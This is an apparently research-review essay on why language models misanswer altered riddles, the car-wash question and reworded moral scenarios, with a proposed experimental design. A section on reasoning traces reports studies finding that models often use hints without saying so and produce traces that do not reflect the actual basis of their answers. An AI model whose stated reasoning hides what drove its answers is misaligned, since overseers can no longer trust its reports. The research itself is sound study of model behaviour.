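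The mixture of items may have helped people too. A participant who had just answered an easy question about fish might have realised that not every question had a trick, whereas the models saw each question on its own. The items came in random order, so comparing only each person's first answer would remove this advantage. That would leave about 50 answers to altered items, enough to detect a gap of 30 points. The advantage was probably modest. When Yan and colleagues showed models five other altered items first, scores rose by only about ten points.

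In a fairer comparison, researchers would recruit people who can recite the originals and give each of them a single altered item. Until someone does this, the claim that people don't make this mistake is based on people who mostly hadn't seen the riddle before.

### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread online in February 2026 avoids this problem, because neither people nor models had a famous version to remember at the time. A user called Kévin posted it on the social network Mastodon on 15 February. He wants to wash his car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should he walk or drive? ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral had all told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

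Four days later, Felix Wunderlich published a larger test for the AI company Opper, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 11 of the 53 chose "drive", but over ten tries only five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, did so every time. Another 33, including GPT-5.2, chose "walk" every time, usually reasoning that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

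These errors can't come from recalling a stored answer, as errors on the trolley and surgeon questions can, because there was no familiar original to recall. The models may well have learned a general habit of recommending a walk for short trips, but that would be a rule of thumb they misapplied rather than the answer to another question.

### The human baseline

Many people objected that humans would fail the test too. Wunderlich therefore asked Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, to put the same forced choice to 10,000 people. 71.5% of them chose "drive". Seven models did better than that. (Wunderlich also writes that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but the scores in the same post make it 46.)

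Wunderlich compares this figure with GPT-5's score of seven right answers in ten tries and concludes that the model was about as reliable as the average human. But the two numbers measure different things, because GPT-5 changed its answer from one try to the next, while each person answered only once. The human result of 71.5% could mean that about seven people in ten would always answer correctly and the rest would always answer incorrectly.

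It is also unclear why 28.5% of people chose "walk". Some may have clicked without reading. Rapidata says it reaches people through optional surveys in mobile apps, which they can take instead of watching an ad, so a correct answer would have earned them nothing extra. But random clicking is unlikely to explain all of these answers. Half of all random clicks would land on "drive", so 57% of participants would have had to click at random. Others may have glanced at the short distance and picked "walk" for the same reason as the models, or imagined a situation in which walking makes sense. Participants had only two buttons and no space to explain their choice, so nobody can tell these groups apart.

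A second human baseline is much higher. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote everyday questions in which an obvious choice fails because of an unstated requirement, as with the car wash. They also wrote a slightly edited version of each question that removes the requirement. Trained raters, paid $35 an hour, chose the more demanding option (driving, for example) in 96.5% of their answers when the requirement applied and 9.8% when it didn't.

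These figures overstate how well people do, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the same ratings determined which questions stayed in the test. They kept 100 of 141 candidate questions, and a question could stay only if at least four of its five raters agreed, so the score leaves out questions that confused people. The Rapidata figure has the opposite weakness, since it comes from one question and from people with little reason to concentrate. People's measured lead over models on such questions therefore depends a good deal on who is asked and how.

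### Is the question ambiguous?

According to IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics on social media thought the answers showed that AI wasn't intelligent, while others blamed the question, which one of them called a "stupid and unclear example".

The best argument for ambiguity comes from Grice's cooperative principle. People don't normally ask questions whose answer is obvious from what they have just said. If somebody sincerely asks whether to walk to the car wash, a cooperative listener may infer that walking is a real option, perhaps because the car is already there or a friend is bringing it, and then "walk" is good advice. This inference relies on the same presumption as charitable misreading, that the user has a sensible purpose, but it is not quite the same because the question contains no alteration to mistake for a slip.

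A few of the models' replies fit this reading. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that the user "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash". Wunderlich objects that the car is at home, but the question doesn't include that detail. If the car were already at the car wash, the reply would make sense.

If doubt about the car's location were the main cause, stating the location should have fixed the problem. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a distance of 100 metres. The model recommended driving in none of 20 trials without extra information, and in six of 20 when told that the user was at home with a Honda Civic in the driveway. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, but even 54% would leave nearly half of the errors unexplained.

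Another change to the prompt helped much more, although it added no information about the car. Jo had the model set out the situation, task, action and result in turn, a framework that people use to prepare for job interviews. The model then recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. In all 17 it described the task as involving the car, such as getting the car to the car wash, while in the other three it described the task as getting the person there.

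So the model could work out that the car had to move, but usually didn't unless it first wrote down what the trip was for. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, this looks like a failure of performance rather than competence. Most of the wrong answers Jo examined mentioned only the distance, and about a fifth added reasons such as saving fuel. In roughly a tenth, the model acknowledged that the car needed to be at the car wash and still recommended walking.

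The remedy works much less well inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, tested the same framework on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when the framework was its only instruction. When the framework was part of a longer prompt of the kind that companies use in their products, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one such prompt and 6 times out of 20 with another.

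Wu, Xue and colleagues found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it in a larger set of questions (*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, 2026). They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but full of numbers that invite a calculation, such as a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. When GLM-5.1 recognised the trap, it still went along with the request 86.2% of the time. The researchers often got a model to state the relevant fact when they removed the surrounding task, and they conclude that models have the common sense but don't apply it. The models' ability to state the fact is less surprising given that the researchers tested cases in which the model had already noticed the problem. They also chose requests that had fooled a model, so the scores don't show how often models fall for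 such traps in ordinary use.

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, told IBM Think that having the models ask where the car was "would get annoying really quickly". His colleague Marina Danilevsky pointed out that people also get angry when a model jumps to conclusions. An easy compromise for this question is to answer, "Drive, unless your car is already there." A model that told the user to walk because it assumed the car was there could have stated that assumption just as briefly.

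### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also recommend driving without taking the car into account. On the first try, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, which take energy to replace. Wunderlich reports that Sonar repeated this argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

Li and colleagues looked for such cases by removing the need for the car. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that still answers "drive" isn't responding to the requirement. Across their 100 pairs, ten models chose the more demanding option in 12% to 39% of trials when nothing required it, compared with 9.8% for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 answered as if the requirement applied in 18% of trials where it didn't, but it was almost never wrong when the requirement did apply, so a test with only that kind of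 question would have missed the problem.

They also tested seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and comparing the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. A model that understood that the car had to come along should favour driving at every distance, while one that assumed the car was already there should treat the two trips alike. None of the models did either. Preference for walking fell with distance on both trips but was weaker throughout for the car wash. Six of the seven still preferred walking at 100 metres, and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

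The purpose of the trip evidently influenced the answer but didn't determine it. The altered facts had a similar effect in the wavering replies that cpldcpu described. A model that was unsure where the car was might produce similar curves, so the curves don't rule out a charitable reading. Jo's driveway result makes that reading less likely, though only for one model.

The original car-wash question no longer works as a test. Danilevsky told IBM Think that models had learned it from the web, and in answers Opper collected later, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and mentioned the "AI car wash test" by name. Models don't seem to apply what they learned to many similar questions. When Li and colleagues asked them in July 2026 whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model said "drive" only 46% of the time. Models now have a stored answer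 to the car-wash question, so the question about a trip to buy a gift card has become an altered item like the others.

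## Moral judgments of reworded scenarios

The trolley and transfusion cases are moral questions, unlike the car-wash question, but their originals are so well known that a wrong answer may be a recall error. Wrong answers to little-known moral scenarios would be more convincing evidence of shallow moral reasoning.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested models on scenarios of this kind. They doubted that models could replace human participants in psychological research. Dillion and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Schröder and colleagues suspected that this agreement depended on the wording, so they changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes just one letter.

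### Guilty prisoners and an honest marathon runner

One original scenario describes someone who worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. In the reworded version, the prisoners are *rightfully* convicted. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating fell from 2.6 for the original to −1.35 for the reworded version. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated them 3.86 and 3.81, respectively.

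The 374 US-based participants rated either the originals or the reworded versions. Four models rated both, ten times each. The table shows some of the average ratings before and after rewording.

| Act, with the change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| *Took a shortcut* / *ran* on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |
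| Closed the elevator before an elderly *neighbor* / *mosquito* got in | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and looked for its *owner* / *key* | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
| Set traps to kill stray *cats* / *rats* | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon along its course slightly lower than cheating in one. Rewording didn't move its average rating across zero in any of the 30 scenarios, but it moved people's average across zero in eight. The model did respond to at least one change, judging killing rats much less severely than killing cats.

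All four models' judgments agreed with people's far less after the rewording. One of the models, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

| Model | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded | Model's own ratings, originals with reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
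| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

For people, the correlation between the original and reworded ratings was only 0.54, because the new meanings changed their judgments.

The near-perfect agreement with people on the originals doesn't show that a model understood the whole sentence. Every original was plainly good or plainly bad, and people's average rating was always about two points or more from zero. A rater who only sorted the 30 acts into good and bad would also reach a correlation of 0.99 with people, and words such as "shame" and "rescued" are usually enough to do that.

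### A slip, a memory or a shallow judgment

Charitable misreading is a poor explanation for these ratings. Schröder and colleagues warned both people and models that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that surprising words "are not errors", a general warning like the one Yan and colleagues used with puzzles. Some of the changes are also unlikely to be slips, such as "mosquito" in place of "neighbor". But Schröder and colleagues had no condition without the warning, so we can't tell how much difference it made. The scenarios also describe single acts rather than dilemmas.

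Recall error in the strict sense is also unlikely. The originals come from published psychology studies, so they may have been in the models' training data, but a sentence about an elder's beard is far less common than the trolley problem. Schröder and colleagues think that models generalize from similar wording rather than similar meaning. On that account, a model gives a low rating to almost any sentence about cutting off an elder's beard, whatever the reason. This is the moral shallowness that critics describe, and these ratings are better evidence for it than any wrong answer to a famous puzzle.

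The evidence still has limits. The two models whose ratings changed least were GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and GPT-4o-mini, a small one. All four models are now more than a year old. They had to give ratings rather than written analyses, and their prompts included sample scenarios with ratings, which may have encouraged them to treat the new sentences as the same kind of scenario.

People's average ratings are an imperfect standard for correct answers. When someone helped a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection instead of across it, people still rated the act 1.76 on average. Many presumably missed the word "into" or took it for a mistake, despite the instructions. People also disagreed widely about the campaign for guilty prisoners. Some may sincerely support early release, but that wouldn't explain GPT-4o-mini's rating of the marathon runner.

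### Edits that shouldn't matter

Shallow judgment might also show up when an edit has no moral significance. A charitable reader may read an odd question as a familiar one, but has no reason to blame a different person because the weather in the story has changed. Recalling a stored answer wouldn't change the verdict either. If verdicts flip under such edits, the cause must be something else, possibly moral shallowness or chance.

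Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They removed a sentence from each post, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault. These small edits flipped 7.5% of the verdicts.

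Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the 7.5% flip rate mostly noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of the posts when they judged the same text three times. But that range counts every post on which the three runs weren't unanimous, whereas the flip rate compares one new run with the majority of three. If a model strays from its usual verdict in one run out of 20, three runs will fail to agree about 14% of the time, but a single new run will differ from the majority only about 6% of the time. If both were measured the same way, chance would probably account for 3 to 6 of the 7.5 points. The edits themselves would then have flipped a few percent of the verdicts, and in some of those posts the missing sentence may have mattered.

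Other changes had much larger effects. Retelling the post from a different point of view, without the forum's usual phrases, flipped 24.3% of verdicts. These flips may be reasonable, since people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, and a careful judge might allow for that. The instructions to the model also changed with the story.

When the researchers left the post unchanged but moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts, although it had given the same verdict every time on 96% of posts in the earlier repeated runs. This is harder to excuse, because neither a slip by the user nor a famous original dilemma can explain it.

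However, the 39% comes from only 100 posts, which the researchers chose to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In half of them, therefore, GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts flipped most easily throughout the study. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were much more stable. If two verdicts are both reasonable, a small change can switch the model from one to the other, so a flip doesn't mean the model ignored the facts.

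Cases with a clearly right answer are a better test. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), models chose between actions such as helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers put a short, unrelated story, for instance about a foul smell, before some of the scenarios. Unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, over 30% less likely, on average, to choose the action that followed a common moral rule. Pleasant and neutral stories also made that choice less likely, which suggests that extra text of any kind disrupted the model's answers. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect in several of the tests.

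Instability of this kind is a different fault from the one in the prisoners scenario. A model whose ratings vary slightly can still respond to a scenario's meaning. GPT-4o-mini hardly changed its ratings when the meaning changed, so its stability might look like a strength in a study that varied only an irrelevant detail such as the weather.

### Naming the trolley problem or describing it

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Johannes Himmelreich repeated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had found that a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers (accepting one death to prevent five) than GPT-4o. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?"

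In March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to this prompt in 14% of replies. When Himmelreich described the situation instead of naming it, GPT-4o answered yes every time. The facts were the same, assuming GPT-4o could identify the situation from its name, so its verdict seems to depend on wording alone.

Most of the difference came from refusals and unclear answers, which made up 69% of GPT-4o's replies to the named version. In another version, Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, and 99% of the replies were yes. He attributes the refusals to the request for personal advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o's moral view changes with the wording, and better evidence that researchers should count refusals separately. Researchers should also repeat their tests, because the same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the original prompt 30% of the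 time nine days earlier.

GPT-4o answered the footbridge case very differently. In that dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing, whether the prompt named the case or described it. Both dilemmas set five lives against one, so its verdicts don't depend only on the number of lives at stake. It may have responded to the moral difference between diverting a trolley and pushing a person. But the usual answers to both dilemmas are well known, and a model that had only memorized them would give the same replies.

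The footbridge results also show that describing a dilemma instead of naming it can affect a model's answers for reasons other than a refusal to give advice. The reasoning model o3-mini endorsed pushing in 2% of replies when the prompt named the dilemma and in 71% when it described it. Refusals fell from 86% to zero, but we can't assume the missing answers would have divided the same way.

GPT-4o-mini answered yes to every version of the trolley question, even one in which Himmelreich had swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". As with the guilty prisoners, its answer stayed the same when it should have changed.

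### What moral competence would require

Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, co-wrote the proposal by Haas and colleagues in *Nature* for testing moral competence. In an article about the proposal in the university's UAB Reporter (2026), he distinguishes moral *performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. GPT-4o-mini performed well in this sense when it approved of freeing the wrongly convicted, but its nearly identical rating for freeing the guilty suggests that it did not base its approval on the prisoners' innocence.

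Millière and Rathkopf draw a different distinction. They ask whether a system *can* meet a standard under ideal conditions, while May asks whether it gives its answers for the right reasons. A model that can take guilt into account but fails to do so here is competent in their sense but hasn't shown competence in May's. Some disagreements about whether models are "morally competent" may come from this difference in meaning.

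According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues want new questions whose details researchers can vary, some of them morally relevant and others not. For example, a competent model should usually judge a lie to one's spouse more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday. Schröder and colleagues mostly varied details that matter, while the surface edits of van Nuenen and Sachdeva were meant to vary details that don't. Varying both kinds of detail in the same scenarios would catch models that never change their judgments as well as models that change them too easily.

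Haas and colleagues also point out that moral standards vary between cultures. This is a fair reason to be cautious about using American ratings as the standard, but it is unlikely to explain why a model would condemn someone for running a marathon.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, break moral competence into abilities that researchers can test separately. A competent judge identifies the morally relevant features of a situation, decides how important each one is, explains why it matters, combines these reasons into a verdict, and recognizes when more information is needed. They use *moral sensitivity* to mean the ability to pick out the relevant features from unfiltered information.

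Researchers compared written answers from six models with answers from people. On 12 scenarios from earlier research, the models did at least as well as people on every ability. They then used 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, but none of the six did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

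The difference was modest. Claude had the lowest score for identifying relevant features, but that score implies that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The human answers were also the best of several for each scenario. Still, a model that reasons adequately but overlooks relevant features has a different problem from one that has no grasp of moral reasons.

Irrelevant details also make a test harder to interpret. As Kilov and colleagues note, readers of a short scenario expect everything in it to matter (Grice's maxim of relevance). A cooperative reader may therefore look for significance in a detail that the tester meant to be irrelevant. This could excuse some of the verdicts that flipped after a sentence was added, but not those that flipped when the instructions were moved.

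Newer research is more favorable to the models. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight models 1,000 scenarios, with and without distractions such as unrelated chat histories. With distractions, the models often listed a different number of relevant features, but the content of the lists stayed similar. Seth Lazar, one of the researchers, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that moral sensitivity in written scenarios "basically seems solved", but acknowledges that the test may be too easy.

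That caution matters here because the test adds distractions but never changes a relevant fact. It also compares the lists using an automatic measure of how similar their meanings are. Such measures can rate two sentences as close even when one word reverses the meaning, so a model that listed "the prisoners are innocent" when they were guilty might have its score lowered very little. A model could therefore do well on this test and still make the mistakes that Schröder and colleagues found.

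### From a missed fact to a lack of understanding

Missing the changed fact does not show that a model lacks moral understanding. A woman who praises the campaign because she misread "rightfully" has made a reading mistake, like someone who mishears "agreed" as "refused" in the transfusion case. We would doubt the woman's moral understanding only if she knew that the prisoners were guilty and praised the campaign as though they were innocent.

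Likewise, a model's wrong verdict shows a lack of moral understanding only if the model registered the fact and still gave it no weight. Giving it too little weight is a lesser fault, and may be no fault if the model had a reasonable competing consideration. For example, someone who opposes long sentences can take the prisoners' guilt into account and still support their release.

The ratings in Schröder and colleagues' study can't establish this condition, because a rating of 3.81 doesn't show how the model interpreted the sentence. GPT-4o-mini judged the rat traps less harshly, so changing a word sometimes had an effect. In the prisoners' case, it may have missed the word "rightfully" or noticed it but disregarded it. Even a written reply that mentioned the prisoners' guilt wouldn't show which happened, since a model can state a changed fact and then ignore it, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did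 with the boat's weight limit. A reply that acknowledged their guilt and then defended the campaign because innocent people shouldn't be in prison would be clear evidence of moral shallowness, provided the model made this kind of error regularly and across many subjects.

Models can often weigh moral facts once they have identified them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines a test on which models scored rather poorly and attributes part of the result to the wording and coverage of the marking criteria. It concludes that in structured dilemmas that are clearly set out, current models can identify moral facts, turn them into considerations and weigh these against each other. It allows that they may fail when they have to work out for themselves what matters.

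### Noticing as part of moral competence

Critics can reply that this excuses the models too easily, because noticing what matters is part of being moral. Kilov and colleagues give the example of coming across an injured person in the street. We see at once that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. Someone who regularly walked past injured people without noticing them would be a poor moral agent, however well they reasoned about injuries that others pointed out. Lazar likewise defines competence as the ability to recognize, understand and act on reasons.

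This reply is right about competence as a whole. A model that rates the campaign for guilty prisoners at 3.81 has failed at moral judgment in that case, even if the only cause was a missed word.

But someone can fail to notice the injured person because of poor eyesight rather than a lack of moral sensitivity. He may take the figure on the ground for a pile of coats. A man who lacks moral sensitivity may see someone bleeding and not treat that as a reason to stop. A model that overlooks the word "dead" in the altered trolley problem may be making the first kind of mistake. It might have answered correctly that corpses can't be saved if it had processed the word.

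Critics also answer that people are responsible for how carefully they look. A driver who hits a cyclist can't excuse himself by saying he didn't see her if he wasn't watching the road. We expect people to take more care when lives are at stake, and a person who read a question about who should die as casually as a riddle would show a moral fault. Models can sometimes read more carefully, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when prompted to list the facts of a trolley problem. If a model can do this but doesn't when someone might be killed, its inattention resembles the driver's.

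The comparison with the driver depends on whether the model's attention responds to moral stakes, which researchers could measure. They could write pairs of altered items, equally long and equally close to their originals, with one about lives and the other about something trivial. They could then count how often a model overlooks the changed word in each. If it overlooked the word equally often in both, it would have a general reading problem, and its failure to take more care over lives would support the critics' charge of negligence. If it overlooked the word less often when lives were at stake, it would show some of the care that the critics say is missing.

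## What the model took the question to be, and a test that would settle it

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model gives a wrong verdict, researchers can read this *reasoning trace*, which may show whether the model missed the changed fact, took it for a mistake in the question, or noticed it and gave it no weight. They can also ask the model to restate the problem.

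### Traces that suspect a mistake

Jang and colleagues sorted faulty traces on altered mathematics problems and puzzles into three types. In *Interpretation Overload*, the model keeps finding new meanings for the question and switches between them. In *Partial Instruction Attention*, it follows only some of the instructions, typically the last or most prominent. In *Input Distrust*, it assumes the text contains a typo, translation mistake or other input error, and dismisses the condition it was given. Input Distrust is charitable misreading stated explicitly, as in the trace where the model took "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typo.

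So models do sometimes write that the user must have made a mistake. The paper's text gives no rate for any of the three types, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it had to follow the instructions. They tried three versions of this hint on two sets of altered problems. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7% on one set, and from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5% on the other. The model had scored 72.8% and 85.5% on the unaltered problems, so the hints closed between 2% and 30% of the gap. The best result is well above the tenth that the "Forced Correct" flag closed on average, but most of the errors remained with every version of the hint.

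The team also measured whether models had registered the altered problem. GPT-4o-mini compared the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution, and a response passed if any step matched. The table shows the results on simplified versions of well-known puzzles.

| Model | Registered the problem, long reasoning (%) | Correct, long reasoning (%) | Correct, no long reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
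| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 37 | 68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97 | 38 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (without long reasoning: DeepSeek V3) | 97 | 51 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 66 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 53 | 73 |

Qwen3-32B passed the check in 96% of its responses and still got 63% of the puzzles wrong. This is weaker evidence against recall error than it seems, because the check is easy to pass. One item describes a parking garage with infinitely many spaces that is only partly full, and asks how the attendant can make room for another car. It is based on Hilbert's hotel, an old puzzle about a *full* hotel with infinitely many rooms, where every guest has to move along by one. The first step of the correct solution is that the garage is only partly full, so a response that copied those words and then moved every car along would pass. The scores therefore suggest that the changed fact often appears in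 the trace, but not that it affects the answer.

Some models seem to find the right reading and then abandon it. When the team cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and made it answer, its score on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, a larger gain than any hint produced. The same cut lowered its score on the unaltered problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. Perhaps doubts about the wording build up as the reasoning gets longer, or the model slips back into the practised method. But OpenAI's o4-mini did better on altered problems when it reasoned for longer.

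Other studies have classified reasoning errors without looking for suspected typos. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o label the steps in 50 traces from five open models. Depending on the model, 18% to 22% of the faulty premises misstated the puzzle's clues and 21% to 23% were assumptions that the clues didn't support. A model that replaced "dead" with "living" would misstate a clue whether it assumed a typo or recalled the old puzzle. The labels are also unreliable, since GPT-4o agreed with human coders only 71% of the time.

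*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) classified errors by the method the model used. On altered versions of a well-known trick question about prices, 95.9% of the models' errors came from applying the original's method. This doesn't show whether the models reasoned shallowly or misread the question charitably either, because a model that assumed the alteration was a mistake would also use the original's method.

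### Whether the trace gives the real reason

Even when a trace gives a suspected typo as the reason for an answer, that suspicion may not have caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the factors that mattered to the model's decision and correctly describes how they combined. Researchers often test this by putting a hint about the answer into the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions that the model used it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned using the hint less than 20% of the time.

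*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a reasoning trace can mislead. In faithful reasoning, the prompt shapes the trace and the trace determines the answer. But the prompt can also determine the answer directly, and the trace may then look like a complete argument even though the model didn't depend on it. With an altered trolley problem, the words "runaway trolley" and "lever" might be enough to produce the answer "pull the lever", while the trace contains reasons that fit that answer.

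Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform well, and that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. It takes little reasoning to work out that dead people can't be saved, so a trace is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer to an altered dilemma like this.

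*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a general way to check a stated reason. The experimenter changes the factor given as decisive in the trace and sees whether the answer changes as the trace implies. If the stated reason is that the user must have meant living people, the experimenter adds a statement that the five really are dead. A model that was reading charitably should then leave the lever alone. If the model still pulls it and gives some other justification, the supposed mistake in the question probably wasn't the reason for its answer. If the model dismisses the added statement as another typo, the check is inconclusive.

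A reasoning trace that never mentions a mistake in the question is also inconclusive, because a model that can use a hint without mentioning it could presumably correct a word the same way.

### Asking for a restatement

A model's restatement of the question is shorter than its reasoning trace and easier to score. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) introduced a prompt that asks the model to rephrase a question before answering it. The prompt was meant to improve answers, but the paper also recommends it for seeing how a model understands a question.

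Its prompts invite the model to add context and detail. This is risky with an altered item because the added detail may come from the familiar original. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) is stricter about what a rewrite may change. A rewrite must keep the entities, quantities, relations, assumptions, constraints and goal, preserve the set of correct answers, and not give the answer away. These rules would also work for marking a model's restatement. For example, "five people are on the track" omits a fact if the text said they were dead, and "the parents refuse" changes one if the text said they agreed.

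No published study appears to have marked restatements of altered moral dilemmas in this way. The model should restate the dilemma in its own words, since Claude Sonnet 4 quoted the whole altered surgeon riddle and still proposed two fathers. The timing also matters. Restating the problem first may improve the model's answer, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to describe the task before giving advice about the car wash. A model that restates the problem after its verdict may adjust the facts to fit. An experimenter can allow for both effects by collecting some verdicts with no restatement, some with one before and some with one after.

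### Children and a naughty teddy bear

Psychologists faced a similar problem with young children. Jean Piaget studied *conservation*, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. In the usual number task, a child sees two equal rows of counters and agrees that they contain the same number. The experimenter then spreads out one row and asks again. Many young children say the longer row has more, and Piaget took this as a sign that they didn't yet understand number.

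In 1974, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested that some of these children had misunderstood the question. An adult who deliberately rearranges the counters and then repeats a question seems to be asking about what just changed. So they had a toy disturb the materials, apparently by accident. In a classroom version described by the video journal JoVE, the experimenter introduces a teddy bear who "escapes from his box and messes up the game".

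Their 80 children were between four years two months and six years three months old, and each saw both kinds of change. Only 13 answered correctly when the experimenter made the change deliberately, but 50 did when it looked accidental. The abstract, copied in *Revisiting Piaget* (2014), concludes that an experimenter's actions can suggest that he is thinking about a different attribute from the one he names. Simply Psychology's *Conservation (Piaget)* reports that younger children also do better when the experimenter asks the question once instead of twice, which fits the same explanation.

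The counters and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, and only the apparent purpose of the question differed. A flag is meant to change the apparent purpose of an altered dilemma in the same way. A single explanation may not be enough, however, because at least 37 of the children could conserve but failed the deliberate version, while 30 failed even when the change looked accidental.

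The bear might have distracted the children, so that they repeated their first answer without looking. One could check this by having the bear take a counter away, since a child who was paying attention would no longer say the rows were equal. A flag needs a similar check. If a flagged model also stops giving the stock answer to the familiar original question, as Gemini 2.0 Pro often did on RoR-Bench, the flag has made it more hesitant without helping it read the question more accurately.

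### Designing the test

A test for models could use the same idea, with enough variation to distinguish the three explanations. It would cross four factors, shown here for the trolley problem.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Flag | None; general ("The wording is deliberate, so answer it as written"); specific ("The five people on the main track are already dead") |
| Edit | Could be a slip (one person on the main track and five on the side track, as if the writer had swapped the numbers); could not be a slip ("The five people died yesterday, and a doctor has confirmed it") |
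| Setting | Familiar (a trolley and a lever); unfamiliar (a burst pipe and a valve) |
| Content | Moral (lives at stake); non-moral (a river-crossing puzzle with an equally small edit) |

With three kinds of flag and two versions of each of the other three factors, there are 24 combinations, or cells. A specific flag has to match its edit, so the flag for the swapped version would be "There is one person on the main track and five on the side track." The unfamiliar cells contain context-shifted items, which mainly test whether the model can handle the logic.

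The model must already know the original dilemmas. When Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models' memory of riddles, all nine could continue some riddles from their opening words, but none could continue others. An experimenter should run that check on every original with every model. The experimenter should also present the unaltered originals under each kind of flag, to detect whether a model has merely become hesitant.

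The experimenter would record three things for each reply. The first is the verdict, which is easiest to grade when the right answer differs from the stock answer, as it does here.

Next, the experimenter should mark whether the restated facts include the changed one, and also ask the model directly, "Were the five people alive?"

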